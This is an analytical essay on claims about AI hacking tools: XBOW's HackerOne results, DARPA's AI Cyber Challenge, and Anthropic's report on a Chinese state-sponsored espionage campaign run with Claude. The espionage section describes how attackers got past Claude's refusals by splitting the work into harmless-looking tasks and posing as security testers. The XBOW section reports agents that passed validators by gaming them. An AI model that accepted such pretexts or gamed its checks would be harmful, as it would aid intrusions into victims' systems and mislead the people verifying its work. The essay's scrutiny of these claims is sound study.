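Signal, HackerOne's own measure of accuracy, would have left out most of these rejections. It excludes duplicates, informative reports and reports the sender withdrew, and XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of the 36 reports that ended as not applicable. With the outcomes in the table, XBOW's Signal would have been between about 5.6 and 6.5 out of 7, depending on whether HackerOne includes triaged reports in the average.

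XBOW also published severity ratings, which it said came from the companies. In the previous 90 days there were 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low ratings, so a third were high or critical. That makes 885 ratings, but companies had accepted only 433 reports in the tool's whole time on the platform. At least 452 of the ratings must therefore belong to reports that were duplicates, undecided or rejected, so the ratings do not show how serious the confirmed flaws were.

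### Many reports and mostly simple flaws

Prins himself raised the objection that the tool had won by volume. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, he compared XBOW to hackers who make a living from many small bugs, and said that such tools did not yet excel in "business impact". He put the tool's score at around 17. CyberScoop called this a reputation score, but 433 accepted reports would earn about 3,000 reputation points before bounties, so he almost certainly meant Impact. A score of 17 is close to the 15 points that HackerOne awards for a bounty slightly below a programme's average.

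XBOW's earlier results support him. In February 2025, the company reported in Prins's *Welcome, Hackbots* that it had reached 11th place in the US with 65 reports since September. Twenty of those, or 31 percent, were critical, compared with 6 percent of the ratings in the 90 days before the June announcement. The tool rose from 11th to first by submitting many more reports, a much smaller share of which were critical.

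Amélie Koran, who has worked in security for Walmart and the US government, looked at the badges on XBOW's HackerOne profile and told CyberScoop that they were for "some of the more basic things you can find with automation", such as data leaks and cross-site scripting. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, disagreed and promised to publish more complex examples. The one flaw that XBOW described in its June announcement was a cross-site scripting vulnerability in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product for connecting to company networks. It was previously unknown, so it was a zero-day in the practitioners' sense, and it affected more than 2,000 machines.

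Nobody has published a full breakdown by type. Dolan-Gavitt conceded in the Hacker News thread that there had been a lot of cross-site scripting, and attributed this mainly to how common the flaw is. By one second-hand account, it made up 90 percent of XBOW's leaderboard score. The share was lower, just over half of 174 reported vulnerabilities, in a separate search of open-source software that Dolan-Gavitt (2025) described in the Black Hat talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*.

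A flaw that is simple to find can still be serious. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* lists remote code execution, the kind of flaw that hit React, among the flaws that automated hackers find reliably, because a given input produces a predictable result. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws these tools find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and to confirm with a program. Koran's description of the findings was probably fair, but they were not necessarily harmless.

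Prins gave a loophole in a company's workflow as an example of what the tools miss. Suppose an online shop lets customers cancel an order after a refund has gone through, so that they are paid twice. Every request looks normal, and only someone who knows what the shop intended would see the problem. XBOW did find one flaw closer to this kind, which let users of the project management program Redmine get past its access rules. But XBOW's staff had given the tool the source code and placed secret text by hand where an ordinary user should not be able to read it.

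### Unpaid programmes and small bounties

XBOW acknowledged that its 303 triaged reports came mostly from unpaid programmes. At seven points each, the 303 reports account for 70 percent of the points the tool earned from accepted reports, before bounties. People who hunt bugs for a living have little reason to search unpaid programmes, so easy flaws are more likely to remain there, and the tool faced less competition for them.

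XBOW looks less impressive when judged by earnings than by points. According to one count made in early 2026 from its public profile, the tool had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since it joined the platform in February 2024. The person who made the count was building a company in the same field and thought professional bug hunters earn much more. De Moor had already told CyberScoop that bounties did not cover the cost of running the tool, which he called "quite compute intensive and not cheap". XBOW gave each task a time budget, and its engineers adjusted the system if a task took more than 100 attempts.

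The flaws could have been serious despite the low earnings, since an unpaid programme pays nothing even for a critical one. But the earnings do show that XBOW had not beaten professional bug hunters at making money, which is what most of them are trying to do, and XBOW never claimed to have earned the most. Some press coverage suggested a broader victory. Jacobs, in *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard*, described the leaderboard as a ranking of the world's most effective bug hunters and said the tool had outpaced thousands of them.

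### What people did before and after each search

XBOW wrote that its tool "requires no human input", but described several jobs that people had done. HackerOne hosted hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than a start-up had the resources to test. Staff helped language models work out which sites each programme allowed them to attack. This sometimes went wrong, and one programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. The company also built a scoring system to pick promising targets, based on features such as login forms, the technology behind a site and protective filters. Other software compared the text and screenshots of sites to group near-identical copies, so that the tool did not test the same site repeatedly.

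Software did much of this, but people had decided what it should look for. De Moor told CyberScoop that someone has to give the tool a web address and possibly login details, and that it then works alone. Ellis called it "autonomous within the scope you set for it", which fits de Moor's description better than "no human input" does.

Critics also objected that XBOW's security team reviewed every report before sending it. XBOW replied that HackerOne's rules required this, which is a good but partial answer. In February, Prins had written that "hackbots", the platform's name for AI hacking tools, must not operate fully autonomously "yet", and that human experts must investigate and confirm each finding before submission. XBOW would have had to review its reports even if its tool had never made a mistake. HackerOne's current *Code of Conduct* keeps the requirement but omits the word "yet".

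XBOW's staff reviewed the reports because of the rule, but the company did not publish how many findings they rejected. The more they rejected, the more the leaderboard score depended on them. De Moor put the false positive rate at between 0 and 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw, which suggests that the reviewers caught some errors but that most of the tool's findings were valid. Nobody outside the company has checked that figure for the HackerOne reports.

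### Checking a finding without a language model

XBOW also answered doubts about accuracy with programs it calls validators, which test each finding before a person sees it. Dolan-Gavitt explained why they are needed with an example from medicine. Suppose a test is right 99 percent of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, it will flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 of those who are well, so only about 1 percent of the positive results are true. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so a language model that is usually right about them will still produce mostly false alarms. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him as telling his audience, "Hopefully, I've given you lots of good reasons not to trust language models" on the subject.

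The validators ask the agent for evidence and check it with ordinary code:

- For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address. A program opens it in a browser and checks that the agent's script really runs on the target's site.
- For SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests that should make the database pause for one second and for five. A program sends both and measures the difference, which CVE-Bench's original grader did not do.
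- For reading secret files, XBOW's staff can hide a long random string on a server. If the agent comes back with the string, it must have got in.

Hidden strings are the most reliable check because an agent cannot guess them, but they require access to the target. XBOW did not have that access on HackerOne, so it had to rely on checks that work from outside. Dolan-Gavitt said these worked well for cross-site scripting and a few similar flaws but were somewhat more prone to false positives for SQL injection and remote code execution. He also said flaws in a site's business logic were inherently hard to check. These checks help explain the pattern critics noticed, because a tool that reports only what it can verify will mostly report flaws that are easy to verify.

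Agents also sometimes passed validation without finding a real vulnerability. The validator for cross-site scripting, for example, did not check what kind of address it had received, so one agent passed by supplying a piece of script instead of a link to the target. XBOW's staff had to find and close such gaps. Despite the phrase "zero false positives" in the talk's title, Dolan-Gavitt noted that even retrieving a hidden string can be a false positive, because some programs let users read any file on purpose. According to XBOW's June announcement, some validators did use a language model.

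Prins praised the validators as a possible solution to false reports from AI. They are a stronger argument for XBOW than its rank, because a company can quickly check a report that includes a working demonstration, whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

### The 2024 test against five penetration testers

XBOW had made a more direct comparison with people ten months before the leaderboard announcement. De Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, reported a test on 104 tasks that XBOW had commissioned from penetration testing firms. They were capture-the-flag challenges, like those in RAND's study, so solving one meant retrieving a hidden piece of text. The tasks were new, so their answers could not be on the web or in a model's training data.

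XBOW hired five penetration testers and gave them 40 hours to solve as many of 104 tasks as they could. The most senior, Federico Muttis, had more than 20 years of experience. He and XBOW's tool each solved 85 percent of the tasks, while the next-best tester solved 59 percent. Together the five testers solved 91 tasks (87.5 percent), three more than the tool. Muttis did best on the hardest tasks, with the tool second, and the tool beat everyone on the easy and medium ones.

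The human scores partly measure speed. The testers had 40 hours for 104 tasks, or about 23 minutes each, so they may have run out of time on some that they could have solved. The tool finished the whole set in 28 minutes, an average of 16 seconds per task, so it was presumably attacking many at once. De Moor did not report how many attempts it made or what the computing cost, so the two times are little evidence of which was more efficient.

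The test compared the tool with one person, the "top human pentester" of De Moor's title, on their ability to exploit flaws that had been planted for them to find. De Moor called this a comparison of "exploitation skills" in the body of the piece, which is narrower than the "capabilities" in his title. A penetration tester working for a client also has to decide where to look, judge whether odd behaviour is a flaw or a feature, and explain the risk, often without knowing whether there is anything to find. False positives could not count against the tool, because a wrong answer only failed to produce the required text.

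De Moor acknowledged that the test took place in a controlled setting and said the next step was real web applications. XBOW later called such tasks "artificial exercises". The HackerOne reports did not have that weakness, since the targets were live and the companies had no reason to flatter XBOW. But the leaderboard lacked a strength of the 2024 test, which gave people and the tool the same tasks.

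### Separate boards for companies

In the summer of 2025, HackerOne began ranking individuals separately from "collectives", a category that includes companies with AI tools. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW was a company with several people and venture funding, and that using AI did not set it apart because many individual hackers used it too. The separate rankings addressed the complaint that a funded team had been competing with people working alone, but not the objections about severity or unpaid programmes.

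On 18 August, Nico Waisman, XBOW's head of security, announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that the tool had also finished first worldwide for the second quarter and that the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard. XBOW stayed on HackerOne to try out experimental features. Waisman wrote that the result proved an AI could "perform at the highest level of security research", but a points total cannot prove that. He also wrote that the tool would take over routine work so that people could look for new classes of vulnerability and for the application-specific bugs "that matter most", which is close to what Prins and Koran had said about its limits.

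Other companies soon claimed high places too. HACKBOX's *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026) put its AI product first for the last quarter of 2025. FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) is more useful because it includes the outcomes. Between April and June 2026, the company's system submitted 150 reports, and programmes accepted 19. Another 58 described real flaws that someone else had already reported. At $5,000 a month, each accepted report cost about $790.

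FireCompass placed third with only 19 accepted reports because it was competing on the new boards. EC-Council (2026), which has invested in the company, said it placed third among US businesses and ahead of XBOW for critical findings. FireCompass's chief executive concluded that attackers with very little money could now be as powerful as the world's top hackers. His figures show only that FireCompass spent $15,000 to get 19 accepted reports and a high place on a board with few serious competitors.

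Sending large numbers of reports has since become much easier. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates a surge in AI-driven reports to February 2026 and puts third-quarter volume 130 percent above the year before. HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and invalid claims. Its timeline calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era", even though XBOW had submitted a thousand reports the year before.

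The best public evidence on XBOW's accuracy in 2026 comes from a test that Aikido, a competitor, paid for. The security firm Doyensec ran both companies' tools on two open-source programs. Pedhapati's *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido* gives the results for one of them, Fider, which collects customer feedback. XBOW reported 25 flaws, of which 24 were real, and Aikido reported 19, of which 17 were real. One false positive in 25 is within the range that de Moor had given, and Aikido had no incentive to make XBOW look accurate.

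The scan took about a week and cost $4,000, which is the price to a customer, not what XBOW spent on computing. Pedhapati's company, Hacktron, then scanned the same program in 27 minutes for $350, and he judged 27 of its 31 findings to be real. He was evaluating his own company's product. Doyensec had also not published the full list of flaws that the other two tools found in Fider, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those 27 findings XBOW had missed.

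## Planted flaws and real ones: the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many flaws XBOW's tool missed on HackerOne, because the total number is unknown. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, avoided this problem by planting flaws in copies of real open-source programs, so they could count how many each system missed. In August 2025, DARPA announced that seven fully automated systems had together found 86 percent of the planted flaws and patched 68 percent. But planted flaws can differ from real ones, and the organisers supplied test programs that led to every flaw.

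### What the systems had to do

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on the system that won the new contest, describes the earlier one as a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". The new contest's targets were real projects written in C or Java, including Wireshark, which inspects network traffic, and systemd, which manages the background services on many Linux computers.

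Forty-two teams entered, and the seven that reached the final each received $2 million to improve their systems. The final's 48 scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by members of Team Atlanta, two other finalist teams and the organisers. In 16 of the challenges, the systems searched a whole program. In the other 32, they received a set of changes to the code and looked only for flaws that the changes had introduced or exposed.

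The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, wrote that human interaction was "strictly prohibited". According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers revoked each team's access to its own cloud account when the round opened. The systems could use commercial language models but had little other internet access, so they could not search for published exploits, which is how Rohlf thought GPT-4 had succeeded in April 2024.

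The guide defines a vulnerability as a flaw that allows a "harness-reachable crash". A harness is a small program that passes input to one part of the software under test. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that reliably caused a crash through one of the supplied harnesses. Teams could earn points in four ways:

- proving a flaw: up to 2 points
- patching a flaw: up to 6 points
- judging whether a bug report from the organisers was correct: up to 1 point
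- correctly linking a proof, a patch and a bug report for the same flaw: up to 7 points, with an equal loss for a wrong link

The value of a proof, patch or judgement fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a team's total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the fraction of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost only about 6 percent of its points, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent.

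A patched program still had to pass its functional tests, and the patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) welcomed this requirement as a reason to repair the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one input. The rules also banned unrealistic repairs, such as fixing an error in how a program frees memory by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

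### 54 flaws out of 63 or 70

DARPA's award slides (Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) first listed 54 of 70 planted flaws as found (77 percent) and 43 as patched (61 percent). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the results to 86 and 68 percent. It did not explain why the total fell by seven, but Zhang and colleagues also count 63. A DARPA podcast still uses 70.

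The corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), also wrongly states that teams patched 68 percent "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patched flaws were 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those the teams found. By coincidence, 68 percent is correct for the semifinal, where teams patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found.

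| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The rise from 37 to 86 percent came partly from better systems and partly from changes to the contest. In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, and it had to work in a more restricted computing environment. To test patching in the final, the organisers made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and the network program shadowsocks easy to find. Those three projects contained 21 of the 63 flaws.

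No single system found 86 percent of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 43 flaws proved by the winner, Team Atlanta, probably including some that nobody had planted, and 28 proved by Trail of Bits. Someone running only one of these systems should therefore expect it to miss many flaws that another would have caught.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Carney, who managed the contest, defined this on his slides as the cost of one success, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement or a link. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right or wrong, excluding duplicates. The $152 figure probably includes duplicates, since one team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

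The cost per successful patch is more useful. Each team's total spending divided by its successful patches was about $1,600 for Theori, which came third, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These amounts cover only computing and language models during the final, not the years of work that went into the systems.

DARPA compared its $152 figure with bug bounties, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is weak because a bounty pays for a real flaw, and a company normally pays only the first person to report it.

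### Three finalists' systems

All seven finalists used both fuzzers and language models, but in different proportions.

Team Atlanta, which brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, used as many methods as it could. Its system, Atlantis, ran several independent bug finders that exchanged promising inputs. It also had eight patching agents and stopped work on a flaw once one of them produced a patch that passed the tests.

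Trail of Bits used language models mainly where conventional tools struggled. Its system, Buttercup, had a model write short Python programs that produced inputs in complicated formats, and a fuzzer then varied those inputs. For patching, one agent diagnosed the cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the patch and a fourth analysed failed attempts. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be good enough if it divided the work well.

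Of the three, the security company Theori relied most heavily on language models. Its system, RoboDuck, collected thousands of suspected flaws, had agents discard the unlikely ones, and had other agents write inputs to trigger the rest. Theori (2025) claimed that RoboDuck was the only finalist with a complete method of proving flaws without fuzzing. Tyler Nighswander, who led the team, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that RoboDuck would still function without its non-AI part. But RoboDuck also ran fuzzers during the final, so its score does not measure what the agents could have done alone.

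The table combines spending figures from Trail of Bits with counts derived from Zhang and colleagues' study.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on language models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Spending on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
| Flaws proved | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Successful patches | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| Share of submitted patches that succeeded | 84% | 79% | 32% |
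| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |

Theori's low patch accuracy probably came partly from its strategy. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which drew on interviews with the teams, RoboDuck would submit up to two speculative patches for every one it had tested against a crashing input. Team Atlanta had switched off speculative patching to avoid penalties. Theori lost about 16 points to inaccuracy penalties, without which it would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits.

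The ranking also depended heavily on whether the systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark's harnesses filled about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 flaws, only two fewer than the winner, but lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code and so finished sixth. Hours before the deadline for changes, Team Atlanta itself had found a line of code that "nearly destroyed our chances."

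### How much fuzzing could do alone

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws a conventional fuzzer could find without a language model. They ran it on the harnesses that led to planted flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness, and repeated the test three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java.

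One reason for the difference is that the Java programs often needed highly structured input, such as a valid spreadsheet, which random changes tend to break. Team Atlanta writes in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* that it soon realised running the standard Java fuzzer on more machines would not solve this. Many of the Java flaws also made a program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle such failures poorly.

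The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. If DARPA's total of 54 is right, fuzzing alone could have found the other 32, so teams probably needed language models for about 40 percent of the flaws they found. Some of the 22 could be reached only through code that decoded or decompressed the input. A fuzzer is unlikely to generate compressed data that unpacks into exactly the right text, but a language model can read the code and write a program that produces it.

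That estimate is rough because nobody reran the finalists' systems without the language models, and some teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. The fuzzer might also have found more with a longer run or better starting inputs. But the researchers had made flaws easier to find by choosing harnesses they knew led to one.

Even so, this comparison with existing tools was much fairer than the one Fang and colleagues made in April 2024. It suggests that language models helped, especially in Java, but that a conventional tool could have found most of the C flaws.

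### What the harnesses and code changes gave away

Someone who examines an unfamiliar program has to work out where an attacker's data can enter and write code, called a harness, that delivers test data there. The contest organisers had already done this for the competitors, and every scored planted flaw was reachable through a supplied harness. Five further challenges had no harnesses, and the organisers did not score them.

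Harnesses did not reveal where the flaws were. The 24 projects had 301 harnesses, including 47 for Wireshark, and the systems still had to work out which ones mattered and what input to send. All the projects were also set up for Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which needs harnesses, so the contest was fairly realistic for maintainers who already use the service.

The contest was less realistic for software with poor harnesses or none, because it left out the difficulty this causes. Such gaps had kept fuzzers from finding the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) had called it unfortunate that DARPA's first example problem came without harnesses or tests, which shows how much a professional team expected to rely on them. DARPA later released a separate tool that writes harnesses, and Zhang and colleagues suggested making harness writing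 part of a future contest.

The code changes were an even stronger hint. Thirty of the 63 flaws were in challenges where the systems received the specific changes to examine. In those with a planted flaw, the changes ran to between 163 and 1,407 lines. Fifteen of the 22 flaws that teams found and the fuzzer missed were in these challenges. The task is realistic, because developers review new changes for mistakes, but it is much easier than finding an old flaw in Wireshark's 4.9 million lines.

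### What planted flaws can and cannot show

Because the organisers know how many flaws they planted, they can measure how many a system misses. They can also give every team the same tasks. A flaw written for the contest has no published exploit that a language model could have memorised, although many of the planted flaws resembled old ones.

Because the organisers knew the right answers, they could also test whether systems recognised false bug reports. They sent out 13 reports, five of them false. Of the systems that judged all 13, the most accurate got ten right. Systems that accepted a report only when they had a matching crash could not show that a false report was false.

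The results depend on which flaws the organisers chose to plant. Some were artificial backdoors in the style of capture-the-flag challenges, marked with the word "flag", and a system could repair them by deleting the marked code. Five others were the same mistake repeated within one function of shadowsocks. In DARPA's *Littoral Bonsai*, a description of one of the systemd challenges, the person who planted a flaw says that being "tricky" to patch was a reason to include it. Choosing flaws this way is sensible for a challenge, but it does not produce a representative sample of real flaws.

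Planted flaws are also easier to find, because comparing the altered program with the public version shows what the organisers changed. DARPA banned such comparisons, as well as attempts to recognise the organisers' code by its style. Neither method would help find a flaw that a developer made by accident.

The contest did not test exploitation either. An input that crashed a program or made it hang was enough to score, even if no attacker could have used the flaw to steal data or run commands. Carney drew a similar distinction in slides under the heading "Bug vs. vulnerability", suggesting that a bug may become a vulnerability when somebody spends enough time on it. The finalists' systems were not built to turn bugs into vulnerabilities, so their results are not evidence that AI can carry out the break-ins that worry incident responders.

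DARPA reported that teams found 18 real flaws during the final, six in C and 12 in Java, and produced 11 patches, all for Java code. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws. Teams had patched 12 of these, or 48 percent, compared with 80 percent of the planted flaws they had found. The sample of real flaws is small, but the difference suggests that success on planted flaws overstates how well the systems could repair real ones.

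### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch can stop a crash and pass every test but still be wrong. To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave crashing inputs for all 63 planted flaws to two simple patching agents, Claude Code and one from Team Atlanta's system. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 percent) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46 percent).

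The rejected patches would have caused trouble in a real project. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it display the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Others either put an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself or fixed only one of several code paths that led to the same bug. Another removed a crash but introduced a memory leak.

Zhang and colleagues put the error rate of the more accurate finalists at 16 to 21 percent, based on Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits. Comparing that rate with the simple agents' may be unfair. Trail of Bits' 79 percent success rate matches its 19 credited patches out of 24, so it seems to reflect the contest's scoring rather than the later expert review. The contest did test patches against other teams' crashing inputs, a test the simple agents' patches did not face, but a similar expert review might still have found more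 errors in the finalists' patches.

Neither figure shows how many patches maintainers would accept. Maintainers, who have to look after a change for years, also care whether it is easy to read and fits the rest of the program. The organisers never submitted the patches for planted flaws to the projects, which had no use for them. Maintainers could accept or reject only the patches for real flaws, and DARPA's announcement did not say whether they had adopted any of the 11.

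### Why the contest drew less hostility

DARPA's claims were as bold as some that practitioners had attacked. Its announcement called the contest a "pivotal inflection point", and Carney said that community members had gone from "AI skeptics to advocates and adopters". He was describing his own programme, and much of the detailed criticism came from participants, so it is hard to tell how widely outside practitioners shared his view. In several ways, though, the contest gave them less to object to.

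Practitioners had built many of the systems. Trail of Bits tests software professionally, and Theori's members had won the capture-the-flag finals at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, eight times. These teams had a financial interest in presenting the contest as a success, but they knew what fuzzers could do and used them rather than leaving them out of the comparison.

DARPA also presented this kind of ability as a way to repair software, whereas the warnings Rohlf had objected to described AI models as dangerous. A failed patch wastes a maintainer's time, but it does not suggest that attackers have a new means of attack.

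DARPA required the finalists to release their code. Four systems were public on the day of the announcement, and the other three were due within weeks. Practitioners could examine the finalists' prompts and tools, whereas Fang and colleagues had kept theirs private. Running the systems was harder because most of them needed large cloud set-ups. Trail of Bits did release a version of Buttercup for laptops. Even with the code available, Zhang and colleagues found that the contest's logs were too sparse to show why a system had missed a particular flaw.

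### Flaws nobody planted

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $200,000 each to find and fix flaws in important software. When the offer ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database programs SQLite and Redis, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid $830,000 of the $1.4 million available, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability.

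The real flaws are better evidence of practical value than the 54 planted ones, because nobody put them there for the contest. The teams were working on widely used programs, some of which had been heavily tested for years. But the total does not show how many false reports the teams sent, how serious the flaws were, how much human work each one took or how many patches maintainers accepted. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the systems' success rate, which the contest could estimate for planted flaws.

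The teams also had to change their systems first. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams adapted the systems to look for real flaws instead of synthetic ones, accept a wider range of inputs, and write reports that people could easily read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices, whose software often comes without source code. The 83 vulnerabilities are evidence that the teams' methods work outside the contest, but they don't show that someone could download the winning code and get the same results.

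Companies that run critical infrastructure, the intended beneficiaries, have been slow to use the systems. Nighswander said Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the technology would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission.

Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said AI had been particularly useful for finding logic bugs, where a program follows its instructions correctly but the instructions are wrong. Prins had said XBOW's tool was weak at finding a similar kind of flaw. If Brown is right, the contest may have understated one of the systems' strengths, because teams could not score points for a logic bug that never causes a crash.

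## What "autonomous" means: Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models for espionage and that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. DARPA could guarantee that its finalists' systems ran without human help, but Anthropic had to infer how much people had done from its records of how the group used Claude. Several practitioners and academics doubted the 80 to 90 percent figure, and it was unclear what it was a percentage of.

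### What Anthropic said happened

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but did not name the victims.

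The attackers had built a framework, a program that ran many copies of Claude Code and connected them to other software. Most of that software was open source, and tools such as its network scanners and password crackers were familiar to any penetration tester. The framework divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, which helped them get round its training to refuse such work.

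Anthropic described six phases:

1. A person chose the target and started the framework.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, often for several targets at once. It catalogued hundreds of services with little human guidance.
3. Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack.
4. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened. People reviewed them and decided whether to enter especially sensitive systems.
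5. Claude extracted data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. A person approved what to take.
6. Claude kept written records throughout, so that another operator could take over. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

Anthropic gave examples with rough times for two of these phases. Finding and exploiting a vulnerability took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes.

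In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic said people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, took this to mean four to six interventions in the whole operation in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. His reading is probably wrong, because the full report uses "campaign" for the attack on a single target. Thirty attacks carried through to the end would then have needed 120 to 180 human decisions. Most attacks failed, some presumably at an early stage, so the real total was probably lower.

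### Four ways to measure autonomy

An operation can be autonomous by one measure and closely supervised by another. Suppose an AI agent carries out 1,000 actions against a target and a person makes six decisions. By share of actions, the agent does 99.4 percent of the work, but that figure depends on what counts as one action. If the agent split every command in two, its share would rise to 99.7 percent for the same work.

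The agent's share is lower when measured by working time. If each action takes 20 seconds, the agent works for about five and a half hours. If the person spends ten minutes on each decision, that adds an hour, and the agent's share is 85 percent. But if building the system took 80 hours, the agent's share of the time spent on the first target falls to 6 percent. Over 30 such targets, it rises to 60 percent, because the building time is spread across all of them.

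The number of human decisions measures how much people supervise the agent. An agent that has to wait for an answer at each decision cannot get past the first one alone, even if there are only six decisions rather than 1,000. What the person is deciding also matters, since approving the use of an exploit is a bigger decision than approving a report's format.

The fourth measure is the share of failures the agent recovers from without human help. If it runs into 50 problems, such as stolen passwords that don't work, and it notices and gets around 20 of them while a person resolves the other 30, it has recovered from 40 percent of its failures.

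Worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, show why the last measure is needed. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

| Measure | Invented AI operation | Worm, once released |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions by software | 99.4% | 100% |
| Share of working time, without preparation | 85% | 100% |
| Human decisions | 6 | 0 |
| Recovery from failure | 20 of 50 problems | Almost none |

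The worm is more autonomous than the AI agent by every measure except recovery from failure. It tries the same exploit on each machine and moves on if the exploit fails. It cannot use an error message to try a different approach, or identify which of a company's databases is worth stealing.

In its shorter post, Anthropic said it believed the espionage campaign was the first documented "large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention", but the WannaCry worm fits that description and came eight years earlier. The full report's wording is safer because Anthropic added that the AI had found vulnerabilities in targets chosen by people and exploited them, which no worm does.

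### Eighty to ninety percent of what?

Anthropic used the same range for several different quantities. Some of them come from Logan Graham's testimony to Congress on 17 December, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

| Source | What AI did 80 to 90 percent of |
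|---|---|
| Anthropic, summary of the full report | "Tactical operations" |
| Anthropic, body of the full report | "All tactical work", with people contributing 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" |
| Anthropic, shorter post | "The campaign" |
| Graham, spoken testimony | The work that people previously had to do |
| Graham, written testimony | Campaign "tasks", the rest being human review and direction |

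"Tactical work" is narrower than "the campaign", because a campaign also includes choosing targets and building the framework, which are hardly tactical. In his spoken version, Graham compared the operation with a hypothetical one carried out by hand. In his written testimony, he also estimated that Claude had done "the work of a 10-person team managed by one human operator". If one person replaced 11, the attackers saved 91 percent of the labour, slightly above the range.

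Anthropic said it based the figure on an analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but did not explain how it turned these into a percentage. It cannot have simply counted actions. By its own published numbers, Claude made thousands of requests at the peak alone and humans made a handful of decisions per target, so Claude's share would have been above 99 percent.

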